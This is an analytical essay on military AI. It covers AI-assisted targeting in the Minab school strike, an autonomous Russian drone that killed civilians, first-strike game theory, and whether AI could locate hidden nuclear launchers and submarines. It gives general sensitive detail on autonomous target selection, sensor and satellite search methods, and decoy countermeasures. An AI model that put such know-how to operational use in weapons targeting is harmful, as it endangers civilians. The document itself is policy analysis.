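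Counts of the dead vary. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175. Klare (2026) gives a figure of more than 170 in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The most detailed count is lower. In April, the prosecutor in Minab, an official of the state under attack, gave a total of 156, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, the unborn child of one teacher, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg puts the number of children killed at 123.

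The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Iran had since walled it off and run it openly as a school, but American records still listed the site as a naval facility. An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019, but the analyst's note about it never reached the people who needed it, partly because the computer systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

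For months the military would not discuss whether AI had contributed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Central Command declined to comment in March. Bloomberg, citing anonymous officials, later reported that Pentagon investigators had identified flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October.

Others, including the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed people. Palantir, Maven's developer, said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

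These accounts can both be true. Officials cited by Hindustan Times say some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If Palantir is right that the software was never meant to do this, the staff were relying on a check that nobody was making. People had made the original mistake years earlier, but AI seems to have affected the review, because people believed that a machine had already done part of it. This is close to what Skitka calls an error of omission, in which people assume nothing is wrong because an automated aid has not alerted them.

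Speed also contributed, though the software was not the only reason for it. The same officials said the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, and they pointed to cuts in civilian-protection staff. Outdated records have also caused such strikes without AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington said the CIA had relied on old maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency.

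The Minab strike alone is not enough to estimate how often AI-assisted targeting goes wrong. It was probably not the only mistake among that day's thousand or more targets. If it had been, the error rate would have been below 0.1%, better than any in the table above, and more than 150 people would still have died. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that both the Minab strike and another February strike, in Lamerd, were war crimes. The Lamerd strike scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people.

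### A drone without a pilot in Zaporizhzhia

In the Ukrainian case, a single weapon finished its attack alone. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which retells a New York Times report, gives the Ukrainian reconstruction. Operators sent the drone towards that gas station. On the final stretch, the target was chosen by software that engineers had apparently trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached a tank.

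Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system had killed civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, uses "fully autonomous", which is somewhat stronger than the details support, since people had picked the gas station. The drone still counts as an autonomous weapon because it selected its final target itself.

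The evidence for autonomy is mostly physical. Ukrainian specialists found drones of this kind that carried small Nvidia computers and had no antennas for remote control. Researchers also said they had read unencrypted data on one computer, including pictures of terrain and code that listed the kinds of object to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars and is widely available from resellers. However, the reconstruction comes largely from one side in the war.

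It is unclear whether autonomy made this attack deadlier. Russian operators had aimed at a place where civilians buy fuel, and a skilled remote pilot might have reached the propane and killed more people. But the software removed the chance to stop the attack. A pilot watching a video link can see a student walk into the frame and, if willing, turn away. This drone had no antenna, so nobody could have called it off on its final approach. In the formula, review would then catch no errors after launch, and a part that costs a few hundred dollars makes this cheap to repeat.

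### Whether better data save lives

The case for the software starts with the fact that older targeting methods also killed many people by mistake. Analysts get tired, files go out of date, and the note about the school in Minab sat unread for almost seven years. A computer could compare every target file with all later notes and images every morning. If one had done this in February, it might have removed the school from the list. A force with better information can also choose a smaller bomb or wait until a street is empty.

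Central Command has responded to Minab by tightening its procedures and using AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir had built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This is a sensible use of AI because it aims to reduce the share of errors that review misses, not to increase the number of nominations. But officers who come to rely on the new check may look less carefully themselves, a risk that Skitka's team measured. Both the officers and the tools will then fail when the note or the image is missing from the data.

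Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries currently use AI targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 figures that put the accuracy of the Maven software at about 60% and that of human analysts at 84%. The software has probably improved since, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish overlooking a tank from mistaking something harmless for one.

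Proponents could settle much of this with data that armed forces either have or could collect. They could compare civilian deaths per strike with and without the software for similar targets, such as vehicles in towns. Auditors could take a random sample of nominations, including ones that reviewers had approved, and investigate each thoroughly to learn how many were wrong. A headquarters could test its reviewers by adding known false targets to the queue, with safeguards against striking them, and counting how many the officers caught. Airport security services already test their screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags.

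Even if targeting software made each strike less prone to error, it could increase the total number of errors by leading to more strikes. Semafor makes this point about autonomous weapons, which might prove safer overall but still produce deadly errors at scale by making more strikes possible. If the software only replaced strikes that would have happened anyway, a lower error rate would mean fewer deaths. If it led a force to attack 20 times as many targets, the error rate would have to fall at least 20-fold to keep the number of wrongful strikes from rising.

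Proponents can argue that faster strikes might save lives by ending a war sooner, but the war with Iran offers little support for this so far. O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months after the opening assault, and Feldstein said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". One war cannot refute the argument, but anyone who makes it should have to show that striking the extra targets shortened the war.

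### Finding out afterwards

Outsiders cannot estimate any of these quantities unless somebody investigates the strikes and publishes the results. The Minab attack was well suited to investigation because the site was known, there was video footage, witnesses survived and the attack drew worldwide attention. The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed it from open sources and interviews. A US official told the AP that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Yet more than 120 days later, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings.

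In July CNN reported that the military had postponed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By October officials were saying that the main investigation had been nearly complete for several months. Advisers to Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had told colleagues that the report would stay internal until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

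There are also fewer people to do this work. In September, the Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth, accusing him of dismantling the department's system for reducing civilian harm and removing its most senior military lawyers. These accusations come from a political opponent, but the officials who spoke to Bloomberg also mentioned the cuts in civilian-protection staff. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that his command was working to improve civilian-harm mitigation, and in October it held a symposium on the subject.

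AI also makes it harder to find out why a review failed, because investigators would need to know what the software displayed, which documents the officer opened and how long the officer spent on them. The notice for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a congressional hearing on 16 September, listed accountability among the urgent questions. The witnesses included Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The warning that Oliverio reported from that hearing, that human approval may not ensure control, also applies to investigations. A log with an officer's name beside every strike proves that somebody approved it, but without a record of what the officer examined, investigators cannot tell whether the officer considered the strike carefully or simply clicked to approve it.

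Wrongful strikes become harder to investigate as their number grows. At the hypothetical rate of 20 a day, a month of war would produce 600 cases, and the Pentagon spent months investigating one. Most would hit a house or a car rather than a school full of children, with fewer witnesses and no reporters. Investigators would miss many of them, so the official error rate would be lower than the real one, which could encourage commanders to trust the software more.

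A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final Minab report within 30 days of its completion. The 30 days would not start until the Pentagon declared the report complete. In October, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the investigation was still going on, while other officials were describing it as almost finished.

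## Why fast strikes can reward attacking first

Faster targeting also changes what a government can expect to gain by starting a war, even if its officers identify every target correctly. If the side that attacks first can destroy most of the weapons the other would use to retaliate, neither side wants to let the other attack first.

Thomas Schelling worked on this problem at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a man who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the burglar may think the man is about to shoot, and shoot first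 to save himself. The man can work this out, so he also has a reason to shoot first.

### The threshold for attacking

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, quantified this fear in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He defined the "critical risk" as the probability of being attacked at which a government would be indifferent between striking first and waiting.

In a simplified version, peace costs 0, striking first costs *a*, and being struck first costs *b*. The government believes that the other side will strike with probability *p*. Waiting then has an expected cost of *p* × *b*, while striking costs *a* whatever the other side was going to do. Attacking pays when:

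*p* × *b* > *a*, or *p* > *a*/*b*

If the loss from striking first (*a*) is 40 and the loss from being struck first (*b*) is 50, the threshold for striking is an 80% chance of being attacked. War is terrible either way and going first reduces the loss only slightly, so a government would have to think an attack very likely before it struck. If speed makes the first blow decisive, *a* might fall to 20 and *b* rise to 100. The threshold is then 20%, so a one-in-four chance of being attacked is enough to make striking first the less harmful choice.

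Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, so a technology that halved both would not change the threshold. A fast strike force is worse because it lowers its owner's *a* and raises the opponent's *b*. The table uses the same invented figures.

| Who has the fast force | Cost of striking first (*a*) | Cost of being struck (*b*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| Only this side | 20 | 50 | 40% |
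| Only the opponent | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Both sides | 20 | 100 | 20% |

When one side buys the force, both thresholds fall to 40%, including that of the side that bought nothing.

Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. He thought they would add little to deterrence, because a Soviet surprise attack could destroy them, but would do great damage if the United States fired first. They would therefore have lowered the critical risk on both sides. He preferred weapons that could survive an attack without adding much to the ability to strike first, such as missiles on submarines.

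### How one side's fear raises the other's

Schelling set out to show that fear multiplies as each side comes to fear the other's fear, but his result was partly reassuring. If both sides are rational and both know the underlying risk that the other will attack, their fears about each other's fears do not make an attack more likely. If that risk is high enough to make one side strike, both strike. Otherwise, neither does. Suppose each government puts the chance that the other simply wants war at 10%, and each would strike first only if the risk of being attacked reached 20%. Both can see that 10% is not enough, so both wait.

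The reassurance disappears once people or machines can make mistakes. If the man on the stairs shoots out of nervousness rather than calculation, the burglar sees that he is nervous and becomes nervous too, which frightens the man further. Schelling found the same effect in a rational government with a warning system that sometimes mistakes a seagull for a bomber. A government that fears an attack will demand less evidence before it fires, and its opponent knows that this makes it more likely to fire because of a seagull.

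Now add false alarms to the example. In a crisis, each side has an even chance of receiving a false alarm that makes an attack look 30% likely. With a threshold of 80%, or even 40%, the government would hold its fire, so its opponent can leave *p* at 10%. With a threshold of 20%, the alarm would provoke a strike. The opponent now has to reckon with a 10% chance of a deliberate attack and a 50% chance of a mistaken one:

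*p* = 1 − (0.90 × 0.50) = 0.55

That is far above the opponent's own threshold of 20%, so the opponent should strike at once, without waiting for an alarm of its own. One side's lower threshold has raised the other side's *p*, even though neither government wants war more than before.

Schelling concluded from his model that a government can be safer if it is visibly bad at surprise attacks. He compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because they can't do business until he has it.

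The simplified model leaves out a great deal. Besides striking or waiting, governments can disperse their aircraft or call the other side. Allies may restrain them or join in. How much a country loses by striking first depends heavily on retaliation, which nobody can measure beforehand, and leaders who are unsure of *a* may prefer to wait.

Peace also usually involves some loss. Leaders may believe that a rival is growing stronger, or want something that they think only war can get them. If the loss from peace is *c*, the threshold becomes (*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*). When *c* is greater than *a*, a government gains by attacking even if it has no fear of being attacked. Ellsberg called his own framework of this kind, at most, "a machine for asking useful questions".

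### How AI could change the costs

The most direct effect of fast strikes comes from hitting many targets at once. If a defender needs an hour to fire 100 missile launchers, an attacker who destroys 20 of them in that hour faces up to 80 missiles, and one who destroys 90 faces up to ten. Targeting software can help staff keep hundreds of target files current and match the targets to weapons in time for a single opening wave. The software lowers *a* for the attacker, if the attacker has enough weapons, and raises *b* for the victim.

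Attacks on leaders and command posts can delay retaliation, which also lowers *a*. But a government that expects such an attack can authorize local commanders in advance to retaliate, so that killing its leaders no longer stops the missiles. This raises *a* again, but it also increases the risk that a frightened commander fires by mistake.

Drones could add to the surprise. Johnson observes that hundreds of cheap drones in a swarm might overwhelm sophisticated defences and prepare the way for bombers, although a single one poses little threat to an F-35 stealth fighter. Agents can also hide drones near their targets before a war, so that no aircraft has to cross a border where radar might detect it. Johnson adds that weapons that can loiter for long periods could make it harder to work out who sent them.

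In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) list the loss of confident attribution as one way deterrence could fail, since an attacker who expects to remain unidentified has less reason to fear retaliation. They wrote for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, and had good reason to look for such dangers. Yet they knew of no AI breakthrough so far that could undermine US military superiority.

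A force of drones and missiles already in place can also attack with little visible mobilisation. An army that has to call up reservists and load tanks onto trains gives its neighbour days of warning, so a neighbour that sees none of this has reason to think no attack is imminent. If an attack doesn't need these preparations, their absence is less reassuring, and *p* stays higher in ordinary times.

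The same technology can make its owner more vulnerable. In an article that Grauer reviewed, Jacquelyn Schneider argues that crises are especially unstable when a military depends on a centralised information system that an enemy can attack. Both sides then have a reason to move first, the enemy to disable the system and the owner to use it while it still works. She expects more stability if both sides rely on dispersed networks. She was writing about digital networks in general, but her argument applies readily to an army that runs its targeting through one software platform and a few data centres.

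### The opening strikes on Iran

Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 combined several of these methods. On 13 June, Israeli forces struck more than a dozen locations, including nuclear sites, military bases and residential areas. Agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, attacked air defences and missile launchers with drones they had smuggled into Iran. Within hours, Israel had killed the chief of Iran's general staff and the head of its Revolutionary Guards. Iran sent drones that morning but did not fire its first large salvo of ballistic missiles until the evening.

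An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press at the time that AI had helped analysts sift through data to choose people and sites to attack, and that this work had begun months earlier. Using AI to help prepare the target list does not mean that software sped up the decisions made on the night.

The attack delayed Iran's retaliation but did not prevent it. Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel over the following days, and the war ended after 12 days.

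Eight months later Israel and the United States attacked together. On 28 February 2026 an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his compound in Tehran. Strikes that day also killed the defence minister and other senior officials at a meeting of Iran's Defence Council. The dead included the two men who had replaced the commanders killed in June.

"Sixty seconds – that's all it took," a former Mossad agent claimed, according to CNA. It is unclear from the quotation when the sixty seconds began or what happened in them. About ten hours passed between Donald Trump's order to proceed and Central Command's announcement that strikes had begun, and Mossad and the CIA had planned the killing beforehand. The hardest part was probably learning where these men would be that morning. AI may have helped, but the CNA commentary offers no evidence that it did. Admiral Cooper's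 much-quoted remarks about turning days into seconds were about American staff work, but Israel carried out this strike.

Iran's leaders met even though the preparations were at least partly visible. The day before, the US ambassador to Israel had told embassy staff by email that anyone who wanted to leave should do so that day.

Speed helped the attackers here because they needed to hit the officials at nearly the same moment, before those who survived the first explosion could scatter. Good intelligence and careful scheduling can make strikes nearly simultaneous with or without AI.

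There is little evidence that the killings shortened the war. An interim leadership council took over the next day, and by 8 March Khamenei's son Mojtaba had succeeded him. Israel killed Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, on 17 March, and Iran was still fighting months later. A slower campaign might have lasted even longer. The 12-day war of 2025 better supports the view that speed brings a quick end, but it settled so little that a larger war followed within a year.

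Neither attack fits Schelling's model well. His burglar shoots pre-emptively, because he expects to be shot at any moment. A preventive attack responds to a more distant danger. Israel has had a policy of attacking hostile states' nuclear programmes before they produce a weapon since at least 1981, when it bombed a reactor in Iraq. In the formula, this policy reflects a belief that *c*, the cost of continued peace, is high. Iran could not have disarmed Israel or the United States with a surprise attack, so fear of one is a poor explanation for their decisions.

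Iran did not strike first in February 2026, even though it had learned in June 2025 how much damage being struck first could do. The model can explain this. A first strike by Iran could not have disarmed its enemies and would have brought on the attack it feared, so *a* was probably close to *b*. If *a* is 95 and *b* is 100, the threshold is 95%. The temptation to pre-empt should be strongest between two states that can each cripple the other, and the wars with Iran do not test that case.

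In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) apply the preventive logic to artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that would be at least as capable as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They argue that if governments came to believe AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, rivals would have an incentive to go to war before anyone obtained it. The argument depends on governments holding that belief firmly enough to fight over it.

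### Attrition in Ukraine

Russia also tried to win quickly. In February 2022 it opened its full-scale invasion with missile strikes across Ukraine and a drive to seize Kyiv. It failed to take the capital, and the two armies were still fighting in the summer of 2026.

*False Sense of Supremacy* (2023), a case study of the war, argues that emerging technologies had given Russia a false sense of supremacy. If so, Russia attacked on a mistaken estimate of *a*. This counts against the view that new technology makes the first blow decisive. But a government acts on the cost it expects, so overconfidence in a weapon can lower the threshold for attacking as much as having a weapon that works.

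Fast targeting has since become routine on both sides, but it has not restored quick victories and may even have made them harder. Drones watch the front line constantly, so a column that gathers for an attack is likely to come under fire before it gets far. Attackers are more exposed than defenders because they have to cross open ground, while defenders can stay in dugouts.

Armies also adapt by dispersing and hardening their forces. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying any one site, independent of the others. If the defender keeps all its aircraft at three bases, the chance of destroying all three is 0.9³, or about 73%. If the defender spreads them over 20 sites, the chance of destroying every site falls to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Concrete shelters and decoys would also lower the chance of destroying each site. Faster software helps the attacker only if it improves the chance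 of finding and destroying each site, or if the strike arrives before the defender has dispersed.

The last possibility is why the war in Ukraine cannot settle the matter. Armies that have fought for years have already scattered and dug in, while a force at its peacetime bases may have done neither. Surprise can still work in a long war, though. In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and damaged or destroyed a number of bombers. The raid succeeded, but the war continued much as before. The war is therefore better evidence against the claim that fast strikes win wars than against the claim that leaders might expect them to.

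### Whether technology causes escalation

In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), Caitlin Talmadge draws on three Cold War cases and sees technology less as a primary cause of escalation than as an intervening variable, "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition for escalation". Leaders who want to escalate look for the means, and a new weapon may provide them.

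South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, a review of her article, describes one of her cases, MC 48, the strategy NATO adopted in 1954. The strategy relied on massive nuclear retaliation when the technology for carrying it out was still rudimentary. By the time NATO could in theory have carried out the plan, its policymakers were becoming more cautious. If weapons drove escalation, the threats should have grown bolder as the weapons improved.

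The reviewer finds a similar pattern in South Asia. When Pakistan sent forces into the Kargil sector of Kashmir in 1999, a year after it and India had tested nuclear weapons, it used a plan drawn up before the tests. In 2019 India launched air strikes inside Pakistan without advanced Rafale fighters, and its prime minister later lamented their absence.

The strikes on Iran also support Talmadge's argument, because the political aims behind them did not come from algorithms. Israel's policy of preventive attack is decades older than its targeting software, and on the first day of the 2026 war both Trump and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, indicated that they wanted regime change.

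Still, an enabling condition can decide whether a war happens. Suppose leaders expect to lose 30 from continued peace. With *a* at 40 and *b* at 50, they would attack only if they put the chance of being attacked above 50%. If new technology then cuts *a* to 20, they would attack even with no fear of the enemy, though their wishes have not changed. Talmadge's conclusion allows for this, since she calls technology "sometimes necessary". Her three cases, which she chose for what they could reveal, cannot establish how often it happens.

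Nuclear weapons may also be a misleading precedent. As they improved, they frightened their owners as well as their enemies, which could explain NATO's growing caution. A precise conventional strike may seem to carry little risk. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a journal roundtable, suggests that new technologies might achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons. Leaders who believe that may lose some of the fear that has restrained them.

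Kroenig emphasizes which states hold military AI, and expects its adoption by the United States and its allies to reinforce the prevailing stability. This claim concerns relations between great powers, so a war on Iran cannot refute it. But the United States and Israel struck first in February 2026, and a rival that watched may not find American speed reassuring.

Talmadge herself accepts that technology can contribute to inadvertent escalation if it makes leaders believe they would gain by moving first. The South Asian reviewer thinks this belief could be more dangerous between India and Pakistan than it was between the superpowers, because India and Pakistan are neighbours, deeply mistrust each other and differ greatly in strength. Pakistan might conclude from India's new air defences and missile submarine that India could strike first and then weaken any retaliation by Pakistan's surviving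 forces.

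## Finding hidden nuclear forces

Pakistan's fear of losing its retaliatory weapons is one version of a problem every nuclear state faces. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that second-strike capability is getting harder to maintain. Their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, lists three ways to protect an arsenal: hardening (such as putting missiles in reinforced silos), concealment, and redundancy (keeping large and varied forces).

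Hardening protects nuclear forces much less than it once did. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. The improvement came from better navigation and guidance, with little contribution from AI.

States therefore depend more on concealment. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases in a crisis and hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. Submarines are even harder to find, and Britain's nuclear force relies entirely on them.

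### What satellites and software can see

American forces struggled to find Iraq's Scud launchers in 1991. Lieber and Press think the launchers would be easier to find now, because the United States has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data faster.

Ordinary satellite cameras are not enough to find hidden nuclear forces. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculate that these cameras can see the ground only about 30% of the time because of darkness and cloud. They also checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a satellite camera could have seen all four at once in less than 1% of the hours.

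Radar works at night and through cloud, but it used to be too expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 military radar satellites would cost $66–95 billion to build and run for 20 years. They could have produced detailed images of a given area only 20–40% of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE has since launched 18 small radar satellites at $5–10 million each. Each one surveys roughly a hundredth as much ground as each satellite in the 2007 study would have, but Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could monitor the Earth's surface persistently.

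No staff could look through that many images, so the attacker would need software to pick out the launchers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI is good at this kind of pattern recognition. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so engineers have photographs to train an algorithm on. Drones could then follow a launcher the software found. Horowitz describes how algorithms might combine all these sources quickly enough to track the launcher in nearly real time.

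### The chance of missing one

Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five survive. The chance that none survives is:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
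| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher still has about a 39% chance of leaving at least one able to fire. Steady improvement could nevertheless be dangerous, as the table shows. Going from 90% to 95% hardly changes the attacker's prospects, but going from 95% to 99% turns a hopeless plan into one a reckless government might consider.

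A smaller force is also easier to destroy completely. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each launcher, the chance that none survives is about 0.5% with 50 launchers and about 7% with 25. Lieber and Press use this kind of reasoning to argue against further cuts in nuclear arsenals.

The attacker also has to hit the launcher before it moves too far. A launcher driving at 60 km/h can be up to 15 km away after 15 minutes, so it may be anywhere within a circle of

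π × 15² ≈ 707 square km

After five minutes, the circle covers only π × 5², or about 79 square km. The area grows with the square of the delay, so cutting the delay to a third cuts the area to a ninth.

Winter-Levy said that in most public models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads. If one warhead destroyed any launcher within 3 km (an invented figure), the attacker would need at least 25 warheads per launcher after 15 minutes and at least three after five minutes. For 50 launchers, the attacker would need at least 1,250 warheads after 15 minutes and at least 150 after five.

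AI can shorten only part of the delay, because the missile still has to reach its target. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, estimates that a submarine's missile would take about ten minutes to fly 2,000 km on an unusually low path. If people had spent the other five minutes recognising the launcher and deciding to fire, perfect software and an instant decision would save that time, but the launcher could still be anywhere in a circle of 314 square km when the missile arrived. The attacker also can't count on correcting the missile's aim in flight. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, explains that American nuclear weapons generally don't depend on outside signals in flight, partly because an enemy could corrupt those signals.

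To cut the delay to five minutes, an attacker would probably need armed drones or aircraft already near the launchers, deep inside a country with air defences. Geography can help the attacker, since a heavy truck has to stay on roads or firm ground. The defender can respond by driving faster. At 90 km/h, the circle a launcher could reach in 15 minutes grows to about 1,590 square km.

### Why one mistake can save many launchers

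The calculation for 50 launchers assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. In a real attack, the attacker would use the same satellites and software to look for all the launchers, so one fault could affect many of the attempts.

An algorithm trained on peacetime photographs might fail if crews changed the outline of every launcher truck on the first day of a war. A jammer that blinded the radar satellites over one province would hide all the launchers there at the same time. If the software could not distinguish 50 real trucks from 150 decoys, the attacker would have to spread its warheads over 200 targets.

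Shared errors don't always favour the defender. In the extreme case, the whole system works 90% of the time and fails completely 10% of the time. The average number of surviving launchers is still five, but the attacker now has a 90% chance of destroying all 50 and a 10% chance of destroying none. A government that trusted its software might find those odds more tempting than the 0.5% chance of total success in the table, although a failure would be far worse.

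An attacker would also struggle to find out which case it was in. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a country may keep its best countermeasures out of its peacetime exercises, so an attacker can't be confident that its algorithms would work in a war. Armies have time to learn from such mistakes in a long conventional war, but an attempt to disarm a nuclear power would have to work the first time.

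Even with perfect tracking, an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons it found. Horowitz notes that the attacker would have to follow launchers across a large country, pass their positions to its forces and hit them all before they moved. It would also have to attack the silos, bombers and submarines at about the same time, because any delay would give the remaining forces a chance to fire.

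### Searching the sea

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and most radio waves. Navies mainly listen for a submarine's machinery (passive sonar) or send out a sound pulse and wait for the echo. Winter-Levy said modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other.

AI could help a navy pick a submarine's faint sounds out of background noise, or combine sonar with magnetic sensors that detect its steel hull. Horowitz also describes the possibility of placing sensors on the seabed in narrow passages that submarines must cross, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

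Radio barely works underwater and sound carries little data, so an underwater drone that detects a submarine may have to surface to report it. Even at a slow 5 knots, a submarine covers just over 9 km in an hour. If the report arrives an hour late, the submarine could be anywhere in about 270 square km of sea, at any of a range of depths. Small drones also have limited battery power, and a navy would need enormous numbers of them to monitor an ocean.

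Pimpale expects satellites to help find submarines. He proposes large satellite fleets that would search for wakes with radar and for the submarines themselves with lasers, which can reach about 200 metres down in clear weather. Fetter and Sankaran are much more doubtful about detecting wakes. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10–20 cm, but radar could probably detect them only if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine travelling 100 metres down at 5 knots would leave no detectable surface waves, and a captain who wants to hide can choose that depth and speed.

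In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined the main technologies proposed for finding submarines, including quantum sensors and satellites. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick (2025) reached a similar view about the next 20 years in *Undersea nuclear forces*.

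Others disagree. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian study of future detection technology by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, warns that it may become impossible for submarines to stay hidden. Asia Times reports that some Chinese articles claim a network of sensors could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%. But Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, note that this would take many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on how each target sounds.

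Missile submarines have sometimes been easier to track than the physics suggests. During parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, according to Lieber and Press. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, while American ones could sail straight into it. Cote (2019) therefore argues that whether submarines can be found depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where.

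That distinction also helps with the dispute over Lieber and Press's article. In their published reply, *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) object that the article gives no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. This is a good objection for the American fleet, but it doesn't show that a country with a few noisier submarines, or one that relies on a small number of missile trucks, is equally safe. Lieber and Press expect that the strongest states can protect their forces and that weaker ones will struggle to.

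### Deception and the need for near certainty

The AI tools that help find hidden nuclear forces can also help hide them. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues that AI may make military deception more effective. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine", which would leave commanders less certain of what they see and so help preserve deterrence.

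Satellites can locate a command vehicle from its radio transmissions, but Fetter and Sankaran suggest that generative AI could help hide it by producing large numbers of false transmissions that sound authentic. They think deploying hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one would be fairly simple and cheap.

Older tricks may also work. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile in a vehicle that looked like a common lorry. Even with the sharpest satellite picture, an analyst could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of ordinary lorries on Soviet roads. A navy can also play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker as a decoy.

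Pimpale replies that a large lead in AI could overcome such defences. He thinks that high costs, more than physical limits, have kept disarming strikes out of reach, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then build satellites and missile interceptors faster than its rival could add weapons. This is possible, but only if AI automates most of the engineering and the rival fails to keep up. Some countermeasures, such as nets over roads, are also so cheap that the defender would be hard to outspend.

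The attacker would need extraordinary confidence in any case. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so one that escaped could destroy the attacker's cities. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who appeared on the podcast with him, asked listeners to imagine a president being told that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president would have to risk the country on that claim without having tested the system in a real attack.

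### The fear of exposure

All this makes a successful disarming strike unlikely for now, at least against a large nuclear power. An attacker would need to be almost sure of success. Even so, the government that might be attacked may be worried enough to take risks merely because it can't be sure the strike would fail.

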